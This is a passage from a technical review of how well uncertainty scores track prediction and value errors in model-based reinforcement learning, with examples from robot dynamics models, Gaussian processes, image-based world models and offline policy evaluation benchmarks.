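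Srinivasan and Knottenbelt judged the method by its returns, which were the best or within one standard deviation of the best on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets for these robots. Returns fell when they lowered the threshold, which let rollouts go further from the data. They attribute the drop to the policy's value estimates becoming too high, but a dynamics model that is less accurate far from the data could also explain it. Without measurements of the dynamics error, we can't tell which explanation is right. The Morse score is still in use, for example in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026).

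Another option is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction is usually worse for inputs unlike the training data, so a high reconstruction error can indicate low density. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes TD3-CVAE, an algorithm that bases its penalty on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. TD3-CVAE has no dynamics model, so its returns can't be evidence about dynamics error.

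### Counting similar transitions

The count-based score that matched SUMO in Qiao and colleagues' replay test comes from Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*. They start from a theorem about how quickly a model improves as it sees the same state and action more often. If a dataset contains n(s, a) transitions from the pair (s, a), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

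TV(P̂, P) ≤ √(2 log(|ℳ|/δ) / n(s, a)).

P̂ and P are the learned and true distributions of the next state, and |ℳ| is the number of candidate models, one of which must be exactly right. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.45 for a pair seen 100 times and 0.22 for one seen 400 times. For a pair seen fewer than 20 times, the bound is above 1 and gives no information, because total variation never exceeds 1.

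The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and that bound falls with the square root of the count, although the abstract describes the error itself as inversely proportional to the count. Like the Lipschitz bound on distance, this bound allows the error to be small where there are few data.

The theorem also doesn't fit D4RL's robots well. Their dynamics have no noise, so one observation of a state-action pair is enough to know its next state. If the model also predicts a single next state, total variation is 1 for any error, however small. And because states and actions are continuous, the data hardly ever contain the same pair twice. Kim and Oh therefore count pairs that receive the same hash code, a short label shared by similar inputs. Their penalty is a rough measure of local density, and its connection with error depends on similar inputs having similar outcomes, which the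 theorem doesn't address.

The approximate count may still track error well. Kim and Oh validated their algorithm by its returns on D4RL, so Qiao and colleagues' replay test is better evidence that the count tracks error than the theorem or the original experiments.

### What Gaussian-process variance leaves out

A Gaussian process has separate formulas for its prediction and its variance. The formula for the prediction is

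μ(x) = k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ y,

where y is the list of recorded outcomes. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so with fixed kernel settings, two systems with recordings at the same inputs have exactly the same variance everywhere, however different their outcomes are.

Suppose a Gaussian process has a standard kernel with a length scale and variance of 1, and one noise-free data point at x = 0, where the outcome was 0. It predicts 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of √(1 − exp(−x²)) at x. The prediction and standard deviation are the same whether the true function is 0 everywhere or 5 sin(6x), because both functions pass through the data point.

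| x | Standard deviation | Error if the truth is 0 | Error if the truth is 5 sin(6x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.40 |

At x = 0.25, the standard deviation is the same in both systems, but the error is 0 in the first and about 5 (20 standard deviations) in the second. In the second system, the largest of the three errors is also at the point with the smallest standard deviation, so ranking the points by standard deviation gives the wrong order.

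Researchers usually fit the length scale and variance to the data, so the outcomes have some influence on the standard deviation. With enough recordings of 5 sin(6x), fitting would produce a much shorter length scale, and the standard deviation would rise faster between data points. But a standard kernel has one length scale for the whole space. A walking robot's motion is smooth while a foot is in the air and abrupt when it lands, so a single length scale is likely to make the variance too large in one phase and too small in the other.

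The variance does limit the error under stronger assumptions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result that, with high probability, the error at every input is at most β times the standard deviation there. The multiplier β depends on B, a limit on how large and how rapidly varying the true function can be. Without noise, β equals B, which would have to be at least 20 to cover the error at x = 0.25 in the example. Like the Lipschitz constant for distance scores, B is unknown for a real robot.

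The result also requires a system that doesn't change. Iten and colleagues point out that when a robot wears out or carries a new load, old recordings keep the variance low even though the dynamics have changed, so the true error can be large at an input that the robot has recorded many times. Distance and density scores have the same problem, because an outdated recording makes an input look as familiar as a recent one does. Iten and colleagues' bound for a changing system has a second term that grows with the total change in the dynamics since the oldest recording in use. Discarding old data reduces this term but raises the variance. In a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, controllers that discarded old data recovered, and one that kept everything did not. This experiment compared control performance and did not test whether variance tracked error.

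### Gaussian-process variance on a pouring robot

In *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling*, Faroni, Odesco and colleagues (2025) used Gaussian-process variance on a physical robot arm that poured dyed water from a wine bottle. The state was the percentage of the receiving container that was full, and an action was a tilt angle and a duration. They trained four Gaussian processes on 5 to 40 pours each and measured the error on 20 test pours. They then used each model to plan sequences of pours that had to end within 2.5 percentage points of a target level. The table compares an ordinary planner with one that avoids high-variance actions. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts.

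| Training pours | Mean squared error | Success, ordinary planner | Success, planner that avoids high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18.6 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 24.5 | 66% | 97% |
| 10 | 25.3 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 33.4 | 64% | 97% |

The errors are large for the task. If they are in squared percentage points, even the best model had a root-mean-square error of 4.3 points, well above the tolerance. Yet the planner that avoided high variance almost always succeeded, which suggests that it chose pours whose outcomes the model predicted more accurately than average.

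Another planner in the study makes that conclusion less certain. It added twice the variance to each predicted level, so it tended to pour too little and then top up. It didn't avoid high-variance actions, but it succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts, about as often as the planner that did. With every model, both planners used more pours than the ordinary one, and the robot measured the level after each pour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from pouring cautiously and checking more often, even if the variance didn't identify which predictions were wrong.

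Faroni and colleagues describe the variance as a proxy for the model's inaccuracy but don't report how the two compare on individual pours. As the training set shrinks, the mean squared error rises and the variance generally does too, but this is a comparison between models trained on different amounts of data. A stopping rule requires a single model's variance to be higher for its worse predictions. The 20 test pours could be used to check this, though a rank correlation from so few would be uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction.

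### Overconfidence in deep kernels

A deep kernel measures similarity on a network's features, so feature collapse can make its variance far too small. With one noise-free data point and the same kernel settings as before, an input at a distance of 3 has a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. If the network maps that input to within 0.1 of the data point in feature space, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, although no data has been added.

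In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) trace this overconfidence to the usual training objective, as van Amersfoort and colleagues do. They tried to prevent it by training most of the network on other data.

They generated 490 artificial tasks from a theory of how the eye encodes images, trained the network on those tasks and then froze it. For each of 86 real cells from a mouse retina, they fitted only a final linear layer and the kernel settings. They then tested the model on images that it had not seen, using the negative log predictive density. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

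½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / 2σ²,

where y is the measured response and lower values are better. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An error of 1 costs 1.4 if the predicted standard deviation is 1, and 48.6 if it is 0.1.

The deep kernel scored better on this measure than a plain kernel on the raw images, so a deep kernel need not be overconfident. But its predictions were also more accurate, which improves the score even if the uncertainty estimates are no better. The score is also an average over test images, so it can be good even if the variance wasn't higher for the worse predictions. Zakirov and Tkačik could use a theory to generate realistic practice tasks. For a robot, a physics simulator might generate them, but the features would then be only as trustworthy as the simulator is in the situations that matter, such as slipping or hitting something.

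## Predictions many steps ahead on a quadruped and in image-based models

Most of the tests so far checked one prediction at a time and left out errors carried over from earlier predictions. Those errors matter for a robot that plans two seconds ahead, because by the end of the plan the predicted state may be far from where the robot's actions would really take it. On a four-legged robot, ensemble disagreement ranked the accumulated errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but the disagreement was about 30 times too small. The same model's own predicted variance was thousands of times too small and showed no sign of ranking the errors.

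### How errors accumulate

A model makes a long forecast by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Let sₜ be the true state after t steps, ŝₜ the predicted one and eₜ the distance between them, with the same actions in both cases. The error at the next step has two parts, the new mistake that the model makes at ŝₜ and the old error, which the real dynamics may stretch or shrink:

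eₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f(ŝₜ, aₜ)‖ + ‖f(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ≤ εₜ + L eₜ.

Here εₜ is the one-step dynamics error at the predicted state, and L is the largest factor by which the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. If εₜ is 0.01 at every step, the accumulated error after 100 steps is at most 0.1 for L = 0.9, 1 for L = 1 and about 26 for L = 1.05.

The scores in the earlier sections at best estimate the one-step error εₜ. Suppose a forecast has drifted a metre to the left of the robot's real path on a flat floor. The robot walks the same way in both places, so the next prediction may be perfect. If it is, a one-step score should be close to zero, even though the accumulated error is still a metre.

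A forecast can go wrong without leaving familiar states. In the recordings of the ANYmal D robot that Singh used, the gait repeats about every 0.54 seconds. If a model's gait ran 4% too fast, its forecast would be about half a cycle ahead after 368 steps (7.4 seconds), probably with the wrong legs in the air. Every predicted state would still look like normal walking, so a distance or density score would stay low throughout.

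Accuracy one step ahead doesn't guarantee accuracy many steps ahead either. Singh trained the same network twice, once on its own predictions fed back over eight steps and once on true inputs only. On held-out recordings, the version trained on true inputs was slightly more accurate one step ahead, though not on every recording. Over 368 steps, its error was 5.9 times as large as the other version's.

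### The Robotic World Model and its two scores

Singh retested the Robotic World Model, which Li, Krause and Hutter published in 2025 as a learned simulator for training robot policies. It is a recurrent network, meaning it carries a memory of earlier steps along with the current state. It starts from 32 recorded steps, then continues from its own predictions. A follow-up, RWM-U, has five output networks, or heads, and subtracts their disagreement from the reward.

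At each step, the published code computes two scores. One is the spread of the five heads' mean predictions, which it uses as the penalty. The other is the average of the heads' predicted standard deviations, which it never uses.

Li, Krause and Hutter claimed that the predicted variance captures the noise in the environment. They also claimed that disagreement closely follows the trend of the prediction error and can therefore serve as a measure of trust. They supported this second claim with a plot, for which Singh found no correlation coefficient, interval or sample size. In a later version of their paper, they added that uncertainty propagates effectively over long forecasts.

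### Good ranking, wrong size

Singh started the published model from recorded steps, gave it the recorded actions, and compared its forecasts with the recorded states. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 with the first 100 steps of all 20 forecasts pooled. RWM-U trains policies on rollouts of that length. One step ahead, with only 20 points, the correlation was 0.83.

The size of the disagreement was much too small. Each row below covers all the steps up to the one named.

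| Steps ahead | Error-to-spread ratio | One-sigma coverage | Two-sigma coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Target | 0.80 | 68% | 95% |

Disagreement underestimates the error even one step ahead, before errors have accumulated. To reach 68% coverage, it would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 42 over 368 steps. A constant penalty weight λ cannot correct for a factor that grows sixfold during the forecast.

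How much this matters depends on how the disagreement is used. Singh points out that the penalty in *MOPO*, which RWM-U follows, is meant to cover the model's new error at each step. For that purpose, the disagreement is at fault only where it falls short of the one-step error. To decide whether to follow a 100-step plan, a robot needs the accumulated error, and the disagreement would be a badly misleading error bar.

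The pooled correlation of 0.90 could in principle come from a score that simply rises with the step number. Singh checked this mainly with linear correlation over the full 368 steps, where the pooled correlation was 0.61. Removing a linear trend in the step number barely changed it (0.60), and comparing the forecasts with each other at the same step raised it to 0.74.

Differences between whole forecasts account for more of the result. Across the 20 forecasts, average disagreement and average error had a correlation of 0.88, so some stretches of walking are harder to predict than others, and disagreement is higher on those. After Singh removed the differences between forecasts and between steps, the correlation was 0.42 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.58). Over the first 8 or 32 steps, the interval included zero. Disagreement is therefore better at identifying which forecasts go badly than when a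 particular forecast goes wrong.

Disagreement also has to track error better than scores that need no extra computation, such as the size of the model's predicted step. Over 100 steps, on 70 shorter stretches cut from the same recordings, disagreement had a linear correlation with error of 0.68, against 0.40 for the size of the predicted step. Over the 368-step forecasts, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47, a difference too small to confirm with 20 forecasts.

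### How much evidence ten recordings provide

The data file has 10,000 rows but only 20 400-step stretches that don't overlap, two from each of the ten recordings. Overlapping stretches aren't independent tests. Two that start one row apart share 399 rows, so scoring both is almost the same as scoring one twice. The first 32 steps of each stretch are used to start the model, and the other 368 to test it.

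Singh calculates each 95% interval by repeatedly drawing 20 stretches at random from the 20, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the statistic each time, for thousands of draws. Drawing whole stretches keeps related errors together, since a forecast that is badly wrong at step 50 is usually wrong at step 51. An earlier version of the analysis treated each combination of stretch and training seed as independent, which made the intervals narrower by a factor of 1.4 on average. Two stretches from one recording may also resemble each other. Drawing whole recordings instead widened the interval for the pooled correlation by 27%, but it still excluded zero.

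The sample is even smaller when a model is tested only on recordings it never saw. Holding out two recordings leaves four stretches, and a sign test on four differences can't give a p-value below 1/8, even if all four agree. Singh's five rounds of training together provide 20 unseen stretches. On these, disagreement had a higher linear correlation with error than the step number did at all four forecast lengths tested. The good ranking is therefore not just a result of testing on training data.

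The size of the disagreement is more sensitive to this problem. For Singh's own models, the error-to-spread ratio over 100 steps was about a third lower on training recordings than on unseen ones. If the published model was trained on the ten test recordings, its coverage on new data could be even lower than 4.6%. RWM-U's first author also told Singh that the released code differs by several revisions from the setup used to train the released model, so that model may not be the one described in the paper.

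Singh ran the retest alone, on one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no one else has repeated the measurements. Singh committed 34 of the 35 decision rules to the project's version history before the relevant results existed, which makes selective reporting less likely. Singh didn't train a policy, and all the recorded actions came from a single one, so the retest can't show whether disagreement still ranks errors well when a new policy tries actions that the old one never took. Lu and colleagues found lower correlations on HalfCheetah in that situation.

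### Averaged inputs and a shared trunk

The published code averages the five heads' predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all of them. Suppose one head places a joint 0.01 too far forward at every step and another places it 0.03 too far forward. Their average is off by 0.02 per step, so after 100 steps the forecast is off by 2. But both heads start step 100 from the same state, so they still differ by only 0.02. If each head continued from its own predictions, they would be off by 1 and 3, and the gap between them would be 2, the same as the error of their average.

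Singh tried this on the published model, and one-sigma coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On a logarithmic scale, the change closed about 75% of the gap between spread and error, so an error-to-spread ratio of 33 would fall to about 2.4. Five-head models tested on unseen recordings improved by a similar amount and reached 42% coverage. The claim that uncertainty propagates effectively is therefore false for the published evaluation code. Singh didn't test the policy-training code, in which each simulated robot follows a single head.

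The five heads also share one recurrent network, the trunk, which processes the history. Each head is a small network on top of the trunk, so 89% of the parameters behind any head's prediction are common to all five. If the trunk discards a detail that determines whether a foot will slip, no head can recover it, and all five predictions will be wrong together.

Singh measured the effect of the shared trunk by replacing the five heads with five separately trained networks. On four unseen stretches, the error-to-spread ratio over 100 steps fell from 10.5 to 5.2, and one-sigma coverage rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. Removing the shared trunk doesn't explain all of the improvement, because about 30% of it came from more accurate predictions and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters. With equal numbers of parameters, the remaining gain was too small to confirm on four stretches.

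Five small heads on one trunk take little more compute than a single network, and they train together, so their disagreement is close to a single-model score. This disagreement ranked errors well, which is encouraging for scores that take little compute. But the comparison with separate networks measured the size of the disagreement, so we don't know whether separate networks would rank errors better.

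### A predicted variance that training drives to zero

Each head also predicts a standard deviation σ, which is a single-model score in the strict sense. In the published model, the average error was 1,827 times the average σ one step ahead and 11,683 times the average σ over 100 steps. Over 100 steps, 0.04% of the true values were within one σ of the prediction.

Li, Krause and Hutter took the low variance as a sign that the environment has little noise. Singh traces it to the training loss. The code draws a random prediction μ + σz, where z is a standard Gaussian random number, and penalizes its squared distance from the recorded value y. The average penalty is

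(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0, however large the model's error is. Under the usual likelihood loss, the best σ is instead the size of the model's typical miss.

An experiment on artificial data supports this explanation. Singh trained the same kind of head on data whose noise varied by a factor of 25 across inputs. With the published loss, σ was 22 times too small and varied by less than 1% across inputs. With the likelihood loss, which the published code contains but doesn't use, σ was about the right size on average but still varied far too little, by a factor of 1.02 to 3.7 depending on the random seed.

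So the published model's tiny variance comes from one choice in its code and is weak evidence about predicted variance in general. Other projects seem to make this choice rarely. Singh examined ten public code repositories with the same kind of variance output and found one that can train it with this loss, which is optional there.

A variance trained with the likelihood loss is a fairer test, and Singh also trained such single-head models. The table compares three kinds of single-head model with the published model on the four stretches from one held-out pair of recordings. For each of the 45 state variables, Singh computed the correlation between σ and the error over 368 steps, then counted the positive correlations.

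| Model | One-sigma coverage, 1 step | One-sigma coverage, 100 steps | Positive correlations, out of 45 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own predictions, published loss | 11.7% | 2.2% | 39 | 0.04 |
| Trained on own predictions, likelihood loss | 42.8% | 9.8% | 21 | 1.00 |
| Trained on true inputs, published loss | 13.0% | 1.2% | 45 | 0.26 |
| Published model | 0.6% | 0.08% | 20 | 0.70 |

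The p-values come from pairing each stretch's σ with the errors of a different stretch. Errors grow during every forecast, so a σ that drifts upward will correlate with the errors from any stretch, and 45 positive correlations out of 45 can be unremarkable. With four stretches there are only 24 possible pairings, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.04. Only one model reached this minimum, and its result is not significant after Singh corrects for the number of tests.

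The likelihood loss gave by far the best coverage, but its σ was nearly constant, varying by about 0.6% of its average, and 21 of the 45 correlations were positive, about what chance would produce. This is the retest's most direct evidence against a properly trained single-model score, but it comes from only four stretches of one gait, where the states may have been too similar for σ to vary much. It doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that maximum predicted variance ranked errors fairly well in replay, because they measured one-step errors on rollouts that covered a much wider range of states.

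Over all 20 stretches, the published model's σ was negatively correlated with the error for each of the 45 variables. Singh reports no rank correlation for σ. The negative signs may mean less than they seem to, because the errors were all growing and even a tiny downward drift in σ would make the correlations negative.

### Image-based models that drift back to familiar states

On the quadruped, disagreement grew by a factor of 1.6 over 368 steps on the held-out pair, while the error grew by a factor of 13. In a model that predicts from camera images, disagreement can even fall while the error rises. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the recurrent state-space model, which the Dreamer family of learning agents uses. The model compresses each image into a short code, called a latent code, and keeps a memory of earlier ones. While the agent is acting,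 every new image corrects the code. An imagined rollout has no new images, so the model predicts each code from the previous one and the policy's action.

Berger and colleagues trained agents in simulation to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. They trained on each of the four tasks five times, with different random seeds. They also trained five extra networks to predict the next code and used their disagreement as the uncertainty score. To measure the true error, they added a decoder that turns a code into the robot's physical state, ran the imagined actions in the simulator from the same starting state, and calculated the average distance between predicted and actual body positions.

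For each task and seed, they picked the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest, and generated 10 imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each. Each point on their curves is an average of 500 rollouts. In rollouts from the low-disagreement states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. In rollouts from the high-disagreement states, disagreement quickly dropped to the same low level, and the error also grew. They report no correlation coefficient, but disagreement and error were negatively correlated over the part of the rollout where disagreement fell as the error rose.

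The decoder can't be the main cause of the growing error. When real images corrected the code before each prediction, the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts the error shrank over time.

Part of the drop in disagreement is probably a selection effect. The researchers chose the unfamiliar starts because their disagreement was highest, and scores picked for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low for the familiar starts. They were chosen for low disagreement, so it should have tended to rise.

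Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an attractor, meaning that imagined rollouts tend to move towards codes that are common in the training data, whether or not the real system would go there. In two-dimensional projections, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of ordinary transitions. By contrast, an ensemble trained on HalfCheetah's physical state became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its members disagreed more. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and leave a formal account of the mechanism to future work.

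These results don't show that disagreement is a bad one-step score, because the experiment didn't check each imagined step separately in the simulator. The model may correctly predict what follows from a state that is familiar but wrong. In the notation above, εₜ would then be small while eₜ stays large.

The model also overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues compared the predicted reward at each step with the reward that the same actions earned in the simulator, averaging over 5,000 rollouts per task. Predictions were accurate when the model received real images but consistently too high when it didn't. A trained agent is mostly doing well in the states it knows, so the model predicts high rewards when it drifts back to them. For example, it might predict that a cheetah that has stumbled will return to running, while the one in the simulator lies on its back. A penalty based on disagreement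 would do little to discourage the policy from relying on that recovery.

The experiment covered only disagreement, but a distance or density score computed on the latent code would probably fall in the same way, because a rollout that moves towards codes like those in the training data gets closer to its nearest neighbor among them. Adding the action to the distance is unlikely to help much, because the policy chooses an action that is typical for the code it receives. This inference assumes that the rollouts approach the training data in the full code, not only in a two-dimensional projection. Computing nearest-neighbor distances for the same rollouts would test it.

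Accumulating the score over a rollout would at least prevent it from recovering. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's rule multiplies a familiarity score across the steps of a rollout, so an unfamiliar start would lower the product at every later step. From a familiar start, however, each step would look about as familiar as the last, so the product would fall at a steady rate and be little better than a count of the steps.

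Berger and colleagues list Seo and colleagues' work among the studies that assume disagreement remains informative in latent rollouts. This assumption is weakest in long imagined rollouts. It is safer when the Jenga system evaluates the operator's next command, because the system has fresh camera images at that point.

### Ending rollouts when disagreement is high

Long forecasts can be stopped early if they become unreliable. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, did this while training the dynamics model itself. They rebuilt RWM-U's five-head model and trained it on about 6 million ANYmal D transitions, 600 times as many as in the file that Singh used. After a warm-up phase, they ended a training rollout at the first step, from the fourth onwards, where the average disagreement reached a threshold. They set the threshold to the disagreement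 two steps ahead at the end of the warm-up. As the model improved, disagreement fell and the rollouts grew longer, up to a limit of 32 steps.

The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out recordings, in normalized units and averaged over three training runs.

| Length of training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
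| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U, rebuilt | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Ended by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Ending rollouts based on disagreement gave the lowest error over 160 steps and used 72% fewer rollout steps than the fixed length of 32. The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so here too, error over a short forecast was a poor guide to error over a longer one.

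These results are only weak evidence that disagreement tracks error. The rule uses an average over a batch of rollouts, so it responds to the model's overall performance and can't identify which rollouts are going wrong. All three baselines also use fixed rollout lengths. A schedule that lengthened the rollouts as training went on might have worked as well, without any uncertainty score.

Zymla and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network. It makes the same prediction ten times, each with a different random set of the network's units switched off, and uses the variance of the ten results as the score. With 10% or 40% of the units off, the rollouts mostly stayed at the four-step minimum, which suggests that the score didn't fall far enough as the model improved. The rollouts grew longer during training only with 80% off. The threshold, which the researchers set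 in the same way each time, was 0.08 at a dropout rate of 10% and 0.38 at 80%, so the score partly reflects how much of the network is switched off.

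## Evidence on value error

Checking a predicted value requires the full sequence of future rewards rather than a single next state, and most experiments on value uncertainty do not include this check. Instead, they compare a score with the variance of an ensemble or measure how much reward an agent earns when it uses the score. One recent study compares a score with the true value error at 120 states in each of two simulated tasks.

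### True values from complete runs

The true value of a state is the average discounted reward over all the runs that could follow from it under the policy. Researchers estimate it by the Monte Carlo method, which means starting n runs from the same state and averaging their totals:

V̂(s) = (1/n) Σ Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = Σ γᵗ rᵢₜ.

Here rᵢₜ is the reward at step t of run i and γ is the discount, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The standard error of the estimate is

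√( Σ (Gᵢ − V̂)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

Four runs with total rewards of 90, 100, 100 and 110 give an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 4.1, and halving the standard error takes about four times as many runs. As with dynamics error, noise in the estimate lowers the correlation between score and error. If the standard error is 5, a correct prediction will appear wrong by about 4 on average. When both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, every run from a state is the same, so one is enough.

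Measuring value error requires long runs because, with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its original weight. A replay test of dynamics error needs one simulator step per state, while a test of value error may need thousands.

Like replay, Monte Carlo runs need an exact starting state, so they are rarely possible on a physical robot. Held-out recordings solve this problem for dynamics error, but they help little with value error because they show only the returns of the policy that was running when they were made.

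### Errors inherited from later states

Suppose state A always leads to state B, where the run ends. The agent predicts the reward at A and the move to B perfectly, but its predicted reward at B is wrong by 10. With γ = 0.99, the value error is 10 at B and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 at A. If the data contain A many times and B never, the distance to the data at A is zero despite this value error of 9.9.

The same mistake 100 steps further on would still produce an error of 3.7 at A. Small mistakes also add up. A reward that is too high by 0.1 at every step of an endless run makes the value too high by 10. The error also depends on the policy, so if another policy avoids B, its value at A may be exactly right.

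Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, call scores "myopic" if they ignore uncertainty further along the policy's path. Distance, density and predicted variance are all myopic. To predict value error, such a score must be summed over the states the policy will visit, or propagated back from them during training.

### Why the Bellman residual is a poor substitute

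There is a cheap quantity that looks as if it should reveal value error. A Q-function Q(s, a) gives the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The correct Q-function equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q at the next step, so one can check how far a learned Q-function is from satisfying this equation. In a deterministic system, the mismatch is

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q(s′, a′)),

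and is known as the Bellman residual or Bellman error. It needs only a recorded transition and the policy's next action.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why the Bellman residual can fail to track value error. If Δ is the value error, the residual equals Δ(s, a) − γΔ(s′, a′), so errors at neighboring steps partly cancel when they have the same sign. With γ = 0.99, a Q-function that is too high by 100 everywhere has a residual of 1, about the same as the average absolute residual of a Q-function that is wrong by 1, up or down at random. The paper proves that an average absolute residual of 1 along the policy's path is compatible with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

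Missing data make this worse. In the chain above, the agent can set Q(A) to the reward at A plus 0.99 times its wrong Q(B). The residual at A is then zero, and if B is not in the data, every residual that can be computed is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that values can always be wrong despite zero residuals when the data lack a state and action that the policy would reach. They conclude that any measure computed from such data must fail in some cases. That includes uncertainty scores, so the useful question is how often they fail in practice.

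To see whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated expert policies on simulated robots from data that noisier versions of the same policies had collected. They estimated the true values by running the expert policies. One training method minimized the residual directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fits the Q-function to targets from a frozen copy of itself. These are the results for HalfCheetah, where a value error of 1 equals the average true value:

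| Noise in the data-collecting policy | Squared residual, direct method | Value error, direct method | Squared residual, fitted Q | Value error, fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2,442 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |

Of the two methods, fitted Q-evaluation has by far the larger residuals but, on all the noisy datasets, the smaller value errors. Within each method, the residual falls by more than 90% between its peak and the noisiest data while the value error rises, so an agent that used the residual as a warning would be most confident where its value estimates were least accurate.

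The residual tracks value error better when the data come from the policy under evaluation. In that case, the average residual and the average value error were strongly correlated among Q-functions trained by the same method. But this correlation compares whole Q-functions rather than individual steps. When the researchers trained on one 1,000-step HalfCheetah run and plotted the residual and the value error at every step, the residual depended more on whether neighboring value errors were similar than on how large they were.

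### Comparing two policies with a stated confidence

Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, built a benchmark that directly tests uncertainty about values, though not value error itself. Each query specifies two policies, a starting state for each, and a number of steps. The method under test must use recorded data to predict which policy will earn more reward over those steps, and attach a confidence to its prediction. The true answers come from Monte Carlo runs in the simulator.

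The benchmark covers four mazes and three D4RL robots, with 1,500 queries for each of five run lengths between 10 and 50 steps. Its starting states go well beyond those in which runs normally begin. Koul and colleagues dropped queries where the two values differed by less than 10, because these were the most ambiguous. A comparison can be right even when both values are badly wrong, as long as they are wrong by similar amounts, so success on this benchmark doesn't require low value error.

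All the tested methods use an ensemble of dynamics models, by default 100 networks. Each network simulates both policies and estimates their values. Voting takes the majority answer on which value is higher, and its confidence is the share of networks that agree, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paired-interval method computes a confidence interval for the average difference between the two values and reports the highest confidence level at which the interval excludes zero. The unpaired version computes a separate interval for each value and checks whether they overlap.

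The main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of queries whose confidence is above a threshold, and risk is the share of wrong answers among them. A lower area should mean the method is less confident when it is wrong.

| Robot | Wrong answers | Area, voting | Area, paired interval | Area, unpaired intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37% | 0.219 | 0.191 | 0.196 |
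| Hopper | 27% | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Walker2d | 16% | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.076 |

Koul and colleagues take these results as evidence that the interval methods have an advantage over voting, but the advantage is probably an artifact of how they draw the curve. They start it at zero risk and zero coverage and join the measured points with straight lines. Suppose a method is wrong on 30% of queries and gives every answer the same confidence. Its curve is a straight line from zero to a risk of 0.3 at full coverage, with an area of 0.15. A method that assigns a different random confidence to every answer is just as uninformative, but its expected area is about 0.3.

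On all three robots, the areas for the paired interval are almost exactly half the share of wrong answers (0.187, 0.135 and 0.080), as they would be if confidence were constant. With 100 networks, the interval for the average difference is so narrow that it nearly always excludes zero, so almost every answer gets close to full confidence. The benchmark's measure of resolution is consistent with this: the thresholds for this method reached only a fifth of the possible coverage levels.

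A second measure counts pairs of queries in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. It also favors a coarse score, because it ignores ties. Neither measure shows how well voting separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve would show this if each tie were counted as half.

Answers were much less accurate over longer runs. On HalfCheetah, 19% were wrong over 10 steps and 43% over 50, compared with about half for guessing. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 100 networks barely changed the area. Any score could serve as the confidence in this benchmark, including a nearest-neighbor distance summed over the simulated steps, but Koul and colleagues tested only ensembles.

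### Rankings of whole policies

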